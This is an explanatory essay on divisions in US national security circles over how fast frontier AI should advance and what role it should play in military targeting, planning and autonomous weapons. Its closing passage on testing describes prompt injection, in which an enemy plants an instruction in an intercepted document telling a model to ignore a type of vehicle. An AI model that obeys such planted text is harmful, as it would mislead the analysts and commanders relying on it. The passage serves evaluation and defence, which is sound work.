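# Why national security communities are divided over the pace and military role of frontier AI

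## What frontier AI is, how armed forces use it, and who is arguing

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States, build most of them, and armed forces have become eager customers. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) now runs such models on office computers and classified networks. Defence officials, officers, analysts and legislators disagree about how fast companies should develop frontier models and what armed forces should let the models do, two questions that public debate often treats as one.

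A person can want AI to develop quickly and still want limits on its military use. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China, the American news agency AP reported. A month earlier, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), he had told Time magazine that he would not let AI make a lethal decision.

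Anthropic comes close to the reverse. In spring 2026 it kept its Claude Mythos model from the public because of how well it could find and exploit software flaws. By then, another Claude model had helped US forces find targets in the war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). Withholding a release is milder than slowing development, but someone who thinks the next generation of models should wait may likewise want soldiers to have the present one.

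Others take the same side on both the pace of AI development and its military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the United States to stay ahead and to use AI at every level of the force. On the opposite side, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites experts who fear unchecked development, as well as American and Chinese security specialists who want guardrails on military AI.

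### Language models, agents and the older image recognition

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and work through problems. Reports, computer code and military orders are all text, so one model can do many jobs without being programmed for each one. This breadth also makes the model hard to test, because no list of tasks covers everything a user might ask of it.

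An AI agent is such a model connected to other software and given a goal. It chooses a step, issues a command (to search a database or run a program, for example), reads the result and chooses the next step, until the task is done. A chatbot's error reaches a person as text, but another system may have acted on an agent's mistaken command before anyone notices the mistake.

The AI that militaries used earlier was much narrower. Gregory Allen, former director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's central AI office from 2018 to 2022, told Good Morning America that in 2019 one would feed drone imagery into a model and learn that there were 20 people in the picture. Testers can score such a system against pictures whose contents they know. Allen said a current model can also indicate that none of the 20 was there the day before and that they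 are standing beside a vehicle of a certain range, then recommend which aircraft or artillery should strike them. Checking that interpretation and recommendation takes an analyst longer than the minute or so needed to recount people in a photograph, and it requires other sources.

### The uses, from office work to nuclear command

Office work is the least consequential use and the best documented. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal platform that began with Google's Gemini, in December 2025, and by May 2026 more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used it. That figure measures use and is little evidence of benefit. In October 2026, the department announced a trial of AI for handling classified material (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Programmers may also use AI, under rules that took effect in September. According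 to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-made change to a function that safety or security depends on.

Armed forces also use frontier models to analyse intelligence. US forces paired Claude with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software, which grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme. The Washington Examiner, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that the combined system sifted classified data from satellites and other surveillance as it arrived. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee that his troops used AI "bots" to turn top-secret intelligence into a version at the lower classification of secret within seconds, so that drone operators could have it. AP's account does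 not identify the model behind the bots.

The little public evidence on cyber operations concerns defence. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who leads the Pentagon's AI effort, said the whole government had to harden its networks because the Mythos model was so good at finding and patching vulnerabilities. He did not identify a unit that had used the model in an operation, defensive or offensive.

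There is better evidence that armed forces use AI for planning, though it comes from an interested party. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used generative AI to write operations orders for US Southern Command's region, which covers Latin America, in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months. The official did not say how the orders compared in quality.

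Target nomination can have lethal consequences. In the Iran campaign, Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets and supplied their locations. They served as a decision-support system, software that sorts information or proposes targets and plans while a person decides. How much the person contributes depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The Pentagon is planning for a smaller human role in some of these steps. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* disclosed in June 2026 that a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April without announcement, refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that a human is always in the loop for critical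 decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing the AI the department uses now.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. Such weapons are older than frontier AI. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Ukrainian intelligence has said that the V2U, a munition Russia deployed in February 2025, can also select and engage targets on its own. As of July 2026, Just Security was aware of no report that the United States had fielded an offensive weapon of this kind, but also of no direct Pentagon denial. The only technologies these accounts name are computer vision and other onboard software. Public sources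 do not show a frontier language model choosing and attacking targets by itself.

The category is nonetheless about to matter more. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots across the forces. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's stated mission is to supply cheap unmanned systems in quantity, and these need not involve a language model.

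No public source reports that a frontier model is used in nuclear command, the chain of people and systems through which a president would order a launch. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would still allow its use in helping to choose nuclear targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

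### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest published text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires what engineers call assurance, which is testing, evaluation and monitoring to show that a system works as intended and stays within its limits. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get new instructions.

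Most new autonomous weapons need approval from a panel of three officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, sit on both panels. The third member is the undersecretary for research and engineering at the first review and the undersecretary for acquisition at the second.

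Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this review. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment are also exempt if a person supervises them and can stop them. The deputy secretary may waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports on both points. It explains that human judgment covers the broader decision about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that the US government has deliberately kept the word "appropriate" flexible so that its meaning can vary with the weapon and the setting. This flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a commander has fallen short of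 the requirement.

The categories can be hard to tell apart in combat. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before the launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person chose.

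For frontier models, the directive's scope may matter more than its standard. It does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapon systems, and it is hard to apply rules written for munitions and the platforms that carry them to a program that proposes targets on a headquarters screen. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for treating the software kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system. Without a change like this, the best-documented lethal use of frontier models could escape the review that a new armed drone would face.

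A revision may be overdue. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump ordered an update within 90 days, or by about 3 September, and a review every year after that. By early December there seems to have been no public report that the Pentagon had issued one. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't, since the April targeting doctrine did not become public for two months. The law requires the defense secretary to tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days, but does not require him to tell the public.

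### Who is arguing, and what each is answerable for

Civilian leaders answer to the president and Congress for policy, money and results. The main ones in this debate are Hegseth, Michael and the White House, who in January 2026 committed the Pentagon to becoming an "AI-first" force. If an adversary moved faster, it would count as their failure. Civilian leaders also hold two of the three votes on every autonomous weapon that goes to senior review.

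Serving officers answer for what happens when their forces use a weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, people who authorise or operate a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, and that duty does not pass to a supplier when the software makes a mistake. Retired officers have experience of command and can criticise policy more freely than serving officers, but they will not answer for the next strike. Their current employers are also relevant when weighing their views. People also move between the groups. Owen West, who runs the project to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command, is a Marine Corps veteran who traded energy at Goldman Sachs.

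Think tanks must answer for the quality of their evidence and, less visibly, to their funders. Their analysts often have inside experience of the institutions they study. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who once worked at the Pentagon, told the Washington Examiner that the Pentagon's access to frontier models was "long overdue". Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director as of May 2026, formerly sat on OpenAI's board.

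Legislators control budgets and can turn Pentagon policy into law. The Senate committee's draft would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Democrats wrote most of that language, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the 10 said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects, some of them at an early stage, are too few to represent all 300, but outsiders rarely get even this much information.

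Companies answer to their owners and, through contracts, to their customers. They know best how their models were trained and where the models fail, but they are neither elected nor part of the military chain of command. This is the root of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which refused to drop its contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth demanded that the contract allow "any lawful use", with no further limits. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars the supplier from defence work.

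Each of these groups is divided, and the armed forces are a clear example. Adm. Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, warned at a special forces conference in Tampa, Florida, that troops must "be very careful" about bringing AI into the use of lethal force, AP reported in May 2026. Hegseth, his superior, had told an audience at SpaceX in January that he would reject any model "that won't allow you to fight wars". Bradley's own staff spoke mostly about paperwork. The command's top enlisted man saw AI taking over administrative tasks, and its head of acquisition wanted it to lighten "mundane" mental work. When AP asked a Pentagon official about Bradley's remarks, the official talked instead about battlefield tools that speed up strikes by identifying targets faster.

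Toner told AP that both descriptions of military AI were true, and that the public tends to underestimate how cautiously the US military approaches new technology. Bradley, who was not asking for a ban, could imagine AI determining what to hit, provided that people had confidence it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Hegseth could accept that condition. They would be more likely to disagree about how much testing it takes to earn such confidence, and whether a force that believes it is in a race can wait for the results.

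## The case for moving fast

In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told commanders and senior officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers intended, but Hegseth did not define the word and may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. In either case, he was telling them to act before they had settled every doubt.

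The first argument is that a force that finds a target and decides what to do about it within minutes can strike before the target moves. At the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, Michael said in June 2026 that once people have chosen a target, AI can combine the weather with the positions of American and allied forces to work out the best moment to strike. The attack then uses fewer resources and is less likely to hit friendly troops. According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), he added that specialists still draw up target lists without AI. That is hard to reconcile with the reports that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets in the Iran war, unless he was distinguishing suggested targets from an approved list.

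Supporters also point to Ukraine. Fox News' *Pentagon's AI battle*, by a writer with decades of Pentagon service, cites reports that AI-guided navigation can raise the accuracy of drone strikes from 10–20% to as much as 70–80%. That would be a large gain, but evidence about navigation doesn't show what a language model adds at a headquarters.

The second step in the argument is that armed forces learn by using the technology. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at a security company, argues that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. Armed forces need years to absorb AI, so an army that begins now finds out early which tasks the models do badly and which data it lacks. A latecomer can learn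 some of this from others, as the Pentagon is doing with Ukraine's cheap drones, but it still has to train its own staff.

Supporters of moving fast argue that China would continue developing AI even if the United States stopped. The US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026 described China as the most capable competitor in AI and judged that it aims to displace the United States as world leader by 2030. According to the Washington Examiner, the New York Times reported that autonomous drones in a Chinese military parade had alarmed the Pentagon, which concluded that it was behind. A parade is weak evidence of how drones perform in combat, but the argument does not depend on China being ahead.

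If AI saves time, practice with it takes years and China keeps going, then delay also harms people. Troops get information later than they could have, and an adversary who notices the gap may be more willing to attack. In his June memorandum on AI and national security, Trump added that AI can make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that waiting is the safe choice. But faulty systems can also kill people, and Hegseth's strategy does not estimate the risk from either delay or faulty systems.

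American companies already sell good models, and the last step in supporters' argument is that the Pentagon's own rules are the main thing keeping those models from the troops. Air University reported that Hegseth promised to treat barriers to data sharing, testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth uses "AI-first" to mean that every part of the department should ask how it would have designed its tactics and routines if current AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild them that way rather than just add AI to existing work.

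Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects" to lead the effort. Three concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new tactics, Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from campaign planning to strikes, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal, an intelligence project, aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours instead of years. Project Grant concerns deterrence, but Hegseth's description is too vague to show what would be built. The other two, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, are for office work. Each project has a single accountable leader, who reports progress monthly and had to give a first demonstration by 9 July. The services, combatant commands and defence agencies each had 30 days to name at least three projects of their own to follow these.

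Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes contracting, hiring, test and evaluation, and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. Michael's office runs a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any "non-statutory" requirement, meaning one not set by an act of Congress. Read literally, this power extends to Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy. But the directive has its own waiver procedure, and Hegseth did not mention it in the strategy. If Congress wrote much of the directive into law, as the Senate committee proposes, the board could no longer waive those parts.

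Programme managers already have to satisfy both Hegseth and Congress. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney, a serving Navy lieutenant, compares the demands of Hegseth's strategy with binding requirements in the defence act for fiscal 2026.

Hegseth also complained of working with models that were "months or years old". He told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which absorbed the JAIC in 2022, to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to military users within 30 days of public release. Meeting that deadline is to be a primary criterion when the department buys models.

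The obvious reason for the 30-day rule is that frontier models improve from month to month. But if Estes is right that integration matters more than small differences in quality, a force could get most of the benefit from a six-month-old model. A better argument for the rule may be that it pushes the department to build a quick way to update models, which it would also need if a model turned out to be faulty.

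GenAI.mil gives some idea of how hard the 30-day rule is to meet. Two months after the platform's December launch, the Department of War announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that OpenAI would join. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT became available only on 31 August, more than six months later, along with xAI's Grok. Adding a new supplier takes more work than updating a model the department already runs, so the delay does not prove a breach of the rule, but it does suggest that 30 days was an ambition when Hegseth set it.

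Hegseth also tied funding to the strategy. Officials will review the funding of military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. The CDAO must measure how much people use AI tools and how the tools affect missions, and the results will largely determine which tools keep their budgets.

### Trump's June memorandum

NSPM-11 gave the policy presidential authority and extended it to the intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, a change that Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. In the White House text, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for making the government dependent on single suppliers, then sets out four "pillars".

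Adoption requires agencies to look for missions in which AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers" and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. Adaptation means tailoring commercial or open-source models from several suppliers to the job, and building AI in-house where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Accountability covers civil liberties. Agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders remain responsible for compliance.

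Assurance, the remaining pillar, has two parts. First, agencies must test that systems are reliable (they work without failure under given conditions), robust (they keep working outside the conditions their designers intended), steerable (developers can shape their behaviour towards chosen objectives) and controllable (people can monitor and correct them). Second, troops must not depend on a system that a company or adversary could disable, degrade or materially change without the government's knowledge and approval.

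Hegseth had listed testing among the blockers, while Trump calls for "rigorous" testing. Someone who supports both could argue that only slow or pointless tests have to go. Trump did ask for plans for a national security test range and for research on reliability. But he gave agencies the same 120 days, until 3 October, to update procurement so that new models would arrive quickly and to submit standard testing methods for review, and he did not make the faster purchases wait for those methods.

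This emphasis on safeguards won some approval outside the Pentagon. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed both the order to update military AI policy and the plans to recruit technical staff.

### Refusing a slowdown

At first the argument was about how quickly the armed forces should adopt existing models. In September 2026 it widened to include whether companies should slow the development of better ones. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for pacing, the deliberate slowing of improvements in frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him.

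Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, rejected the idea on 23 September, hours before President Xi Jinping was due to arrive in the United States. He acknowledged that any technology carries risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reported. He said American companies were ahead and the Pentagon wanted to use their lead. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink made the same argument to Politico. According to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, he said winning the AI race was probably one of the country's most important military and economic tasks, and one it must not fail at. Michael had said in January that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

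Stanley's phrase is an effective argument against a slowdown that would bind only American companies, but not against the joint pause that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate.

A recently departed senior official also used the disarmament comparison, but applied it to the possibility that the government might stop using Anthropic's Mythos. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which draws on the New York Times, reports that the National Security Agency has been testing the model, both on American military networks and in searches for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The comparison fits better here, because giving up a tool already in use is closer to disarmament than improving the next one more slowly.

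Pentagon officials opposed a pause under President Biden too. In May 2023 the department's chief information officer, John Sherman, rejected an open letter's call for a halt with a flat "No" and warned that stopping could let China or Russia take the lead (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). He also stressed that the United States could move ahead responsibly.

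### Outside support and a new command

Some of the push for speed comes from outside the Pentagon's leadership. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wants a Digital Command and a Digital Warfare Corps. Its leaders argue that sensors, AI and autonomy could offset an adversary's larger numbers of people and equipment (Waterman, 2025, *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command*). The Pentagon veteran writing for Fox News also wants commanders to be able to use AI without a company's veto, but insists that a human stay in the kill chain.

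Senators also supported moving faster. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill permits, but does not require, a four-star command for unmanned systems, according to the committee's own summary. In June, committee staff explained to Defense One (2026) that the command would "integrate, and go fast", with special powers over testing, and eventually hand the work over to the services.

The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September will be the country's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). In April he had spoken of a smaller command under an existing one. He justified the new command by saying that the "pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", The Korea Times reported. West and a Navy SEAL, Senior Chief Max Strasiser, will guide it for the first year while Hegseth looks for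 a permanent commander, according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The Pentagon had also asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $226 million, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). A request for roughly 240 times as much money is hard to dismiss as rhetoric.

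### What the GenAI.mil figures measure

GenAI.mil is the supporters' best evidence that rules were the obstacle to adoption. About 80,000 people in the department used AI before the platform launched, and two months later it had more than one million users. According to Michael, people already knew from private life what the tools could do, but did not have them at work and could not tell what the rules allowed. The rapid growth makes his explanation convincing, at least for office software.

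The later figures are harder to interpret because officials have not always counted the same thing. In April, an official reported 1.2 million "discrete users", according to DefenseScoop (2026). In June, Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". The Department of War counted 1.6 million who "have used" the platform in its first six months, a running total that includes anyone who tried it once.

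By late May, 1.3 million users had entered about 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is an average of about 44 each since December, or roughly two a week, so Michael's claim of "every day" use is almost certainly wrong for most of them.

Use has probably grown since. Fortune reported 1.7 million users at the start of September. Later that month Stanley spoke of up to two million people a week, though the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, suggests the figure came from a single busy week. Two million would be more than half of the workforce, which officials put at 3 to 3.5 million.

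None of these counts shows whether the work got better. Michael's examples were job descriptions and a report to Congress that took five hours of staff time instead of 200. Another official said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to produce its best report in five years, but he did not identify the report, so outsiders cannot judge it. Rogelberg (2026) concluded in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* that the quality of the output remained unproven. Training also lags behind use. When Michael claimed 1.5 million users, only about one in 30, or 50,000 people, had signed up for courses, and there was a waiting list.

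The strongest objection from within the case for speed is that using AI widely does not necessarily bring military advantage. A force could give all its staff a chatbot and be no better at finding submarines or supplying ammunition. Hegseth's own strategy requires measures of mission impact as well as use, but officials have mostly publicised the figures on use. Michael conceded that the GenAI.mil figures cover "the average employee", not the troops in Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East.

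He replies that simple uses will grow into harder ones as people get used to the tools and the department writes suitable policies. He also expects gains before any fighting starts, for example from AI that helps engineers simulate a weapon before they build it. Estes's argument supports the first claim, because if the advantage lies in making AI part of daily work, it would begin with a large body of experienced users. Procedure may not be the main obstacle to the harder uses. Michael said they would need more computing power, for which the Pentagon wants close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027, and he worried about electricity and local opposition to data centres, neither of which the Barrier Removal Board can waive.

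Whether the reply is right depends on how well habits formed on paperwork carry over to combat. Someone who asks GenAI.mil for a job description can correct the result before anyone relies on it. An officer using Agent Network during a strike may have only seconds to notice a mistake. The experience of two million people drafting documents provides little evidence about how often that officer would catch it.

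## The case for adopting AI only as fast as it can be tested

The Pentagon could measure how often an officer catches a model's mistakes before relying on that officer in a strike. Some serving commanders, former heads of Pentagon AI offices and think-tank analysts want that kind of testing done first. They don't oppose military AI, and some spent years trying to get the armed forces to use it. They think each tool should reach the troops as soon as testers can show that it works for a particular job. Many also expect this to get tools into use sooner than waiving the tests would, because commanders don't use tools they distrust.

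### Does testing make adoption faster?

One reason to adopt AI only as fast as it can be tested is that units sometimes avoid using equipment they doubt. During the US Navy's fighting with Yemen's Houthi militants in 2024, a warship captain put off an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat, according to a defence official cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, also describes helicopter units assigned to pair Shadow drones with their Apaches. Some left the Shadows behind when they deployed because they had more reliable aircraft for surveillance, yet the Army kept the programme going until 2025.

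These cases are evidence that soldiers will set aside equipment their headquarters has chosen, but they are weaker evidence that testing would have changed the soldiers' minds. Steckler blames the captain's hesitation on a lack of doctrine and training. A test could have revealed that the Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle, but it could not have fixed those faults.

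Toner explained such caution to AP by saying that commanders want their missions to succeed, and that for them success includes avoiding friendly fire, civilian deaths and strikes on the wrong target. This is an expert's judgment of how commanders think, and it fits the captain's behaviour.

But people also adopt tools that nobody has tested thoroughly. Few of GenAI.mil's first million users are likely to have waited for an independent evaluation. People can also trust a system too much in combat. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the largely automatic system had conditioned its operators to trust it without question. Distrust probably slows adoption most where users have an alternative and would suffer from a failure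 themselves. Elsewhere, good tests may have to lower people's trust.

Supporters add that systems lose users when they fail in the field. The Biden administration's Replicator programme bought Switchblade attack drones quickly by Pentagon standards. But limited early testing left the drones unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine, and they performed poorly. Kane and Chaudhry expect language models to lose users in a similar way, because operators who discover a model's faults for themselves learn to work around it.

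Whether testing saves more time than it takes is a matter of judgment. Neither Steckler nor Kane and Chaudhry compare how quickly units adopt tested and untested models, and a fair comparison would be hard to arrange.

### The serving and retired officers

In May, Bradley, the special operations commander, made confidence in where the violence would fall a condition for letting AI determine targets. Testers can measure that at least in part, but Bradley did not set a passing standard or say who should decide when a system had met it. He also did not claim that testing would speed anything up.

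At Special Operations Forces Week the same month, Michael said the Pentagon was embedding AI in its systems so that troops could be faster, more precise and "as lethal as possible" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). Both he and Bradley want precision, but Michael spoke of it as something AI provides, while Bradley wants proof that AI can provide it.

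Retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven and was the JAIC's first director, has been blunter. He left the Air Force in 2020 after 36 years and, according to Just Security's *Lt. Gen. (ret.) John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, still advises on AI for national security. In February 2026, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, he wrote on social media that "No LLM [large language model], anywhere, in its current form" should go into a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". Marcus reprinted the comment in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*.

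In his longer remarks in Briefly's *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat*, Shanahan argued that Directive 3000.09 would not, at least in theory, allow such a weapon without enough human oversight, so Anthropic's refusal seemed reasonable to him. So did its limit on mass surveillance. He also wrote that frontier models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings" and that relying on them too much at this stage was "a recipe for catastrophe".

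Yet he acknowledged that the government already used Claude widely, including in classified settings (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*). Perhaps he objected to dependence on the models rather than to every use of them. His comments appear to rest on experience, not on test results. Because he specified "in its current form," he might judge a later model differently.

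Shanahan is hard to dismiss as hostile to military AI, because he was running Maven when Google's employees protested against the company's part in it and Google declined to renew its contract. He wrote that people might expect him to side with the Pentagon this time, but that he sympathized more with Anthropic than he had with Google in 2018. He wanted government, industry and universities to work out rules for every company's frontier models, rather than a public fight with one supplier.

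*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would wipe out humanity. Commenting on the book, Shanahan doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction, though he allows that his doubt may reflect "a failure of imagination". He stops well short of endorsing a halt, but he goes further than calling for better tests. He thinks the book's proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration and sees "no better time" for prudent steps against the worst outcomes.

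Michael Groen, a retired Marine lieutenant general who succeeded Shanahan at the JAIC, does not seem to have commented publicly on the 2026 dispute. In an older Breaking Defense article by Freedberg, he and Shanahan called generative AI's potential too big to ignore, but said its tendency to make things up was "a showstopper" for the time being. Groen may see current models differently. He now works with a range of technology companies, according to Marine Corps Logistics Command's *Michael Groen*.

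### A false choice?

Several former officials deny that speed and responsibility conflict. Radha Plumb, who used to run the CDAO, and Michael Horowitz, a former senior Pentagon official for emerging capabilities, call the choice a "false dichotomy" in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Their main example is a programme to link American command centres, in which troops worked directly with software developers. The programme had a usable first version within 18 months and spread worldwide six months later.

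The example shows that the Pentagon can quickly deploy what the article calls validated tools, but not that validation caused the speed. The article attributes the speed to changing the technology and the working process together. Most of the article argues for faster adoption. It objects that concerns about military AI sometimes slow its spread, and that the people who raise them misunderstand the Pentagon's existing safeguards. Hegseth's supporters could agree with much of that.

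Kane and Chaudhry make a more specific case for testing. Kane spent nine years at the US watchdog for reconstruction in Afghanistan, and Chaudhry works on national security at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They point out that the Pentagon's older AI systems do one task and stay fixed, so a test result remains valid for a long time. Suppliers update frontier models every few months, so testing once before deployment is no longer enough. A pass in March may be a poor guide to the version that troops are using in September.

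In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, argues that testers should accredit models for specific uses and never grant a general "safe for government" seal. He says general models could organise the work, but narrower tools that have passed tests for their function should carry it out.

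An episode from spring 2026 suggests why AI needs to be tested for the specific use it is put to. An AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and US forces nearly boarded it, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, which attributes the account to the Department of War. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which favours moving fast, said an analyst appeared to have used a chatbot not designed for targeting. The outlet is partisan and gives few details, but a chatbot that passes every test for summarising documents could still fail in this way.

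### Testing a model on one task

Suppose the Army wants a frontier model to find mobile rocket launchers in satellite images. Testers first have to define the job, including who reads the output and what happens next. Analysts can tolerate many false alarms if the model only flags images for a second look, but not if its findings go straight into a list of proposed targets.

The testers then need images that the model has not seen and whose right answers they know from other sources. Some should show rain, dust and smoke, and others decoys, since both sides in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood weapons. Steckler recalls that US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

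Human analysts review the same images to provide a baseline for the system's score. In the XVIII Airborne Corps's evaluations, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with 84% for the analysts. Maven relied mainly on older image recognition, so these results do not indicate how well a current language model would perform, but they show that the Pentagon knows how to run such a comparison.

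Overall accuracy can also hide the error that matters most. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, and a model finds 90% of the launchers but wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles, it will produce 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of its alerts will be right. Testers need to count missed launchers and false alarms separately and use a realistic mix of vehicles.

Language models need further checks. Testers can ask where the launcher is in an image that contains none, to see whether the model invents one. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models made up answers about non-existent things as much as 94% of the time. HalluLens uses written questions, so its results can't predict errors with images, but they are a good reason to test for such errors. Testers should also try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the material a model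 reads. An enemy might plant a sentence in an intercepted document telling the model to ignore a certain type of vehicle.

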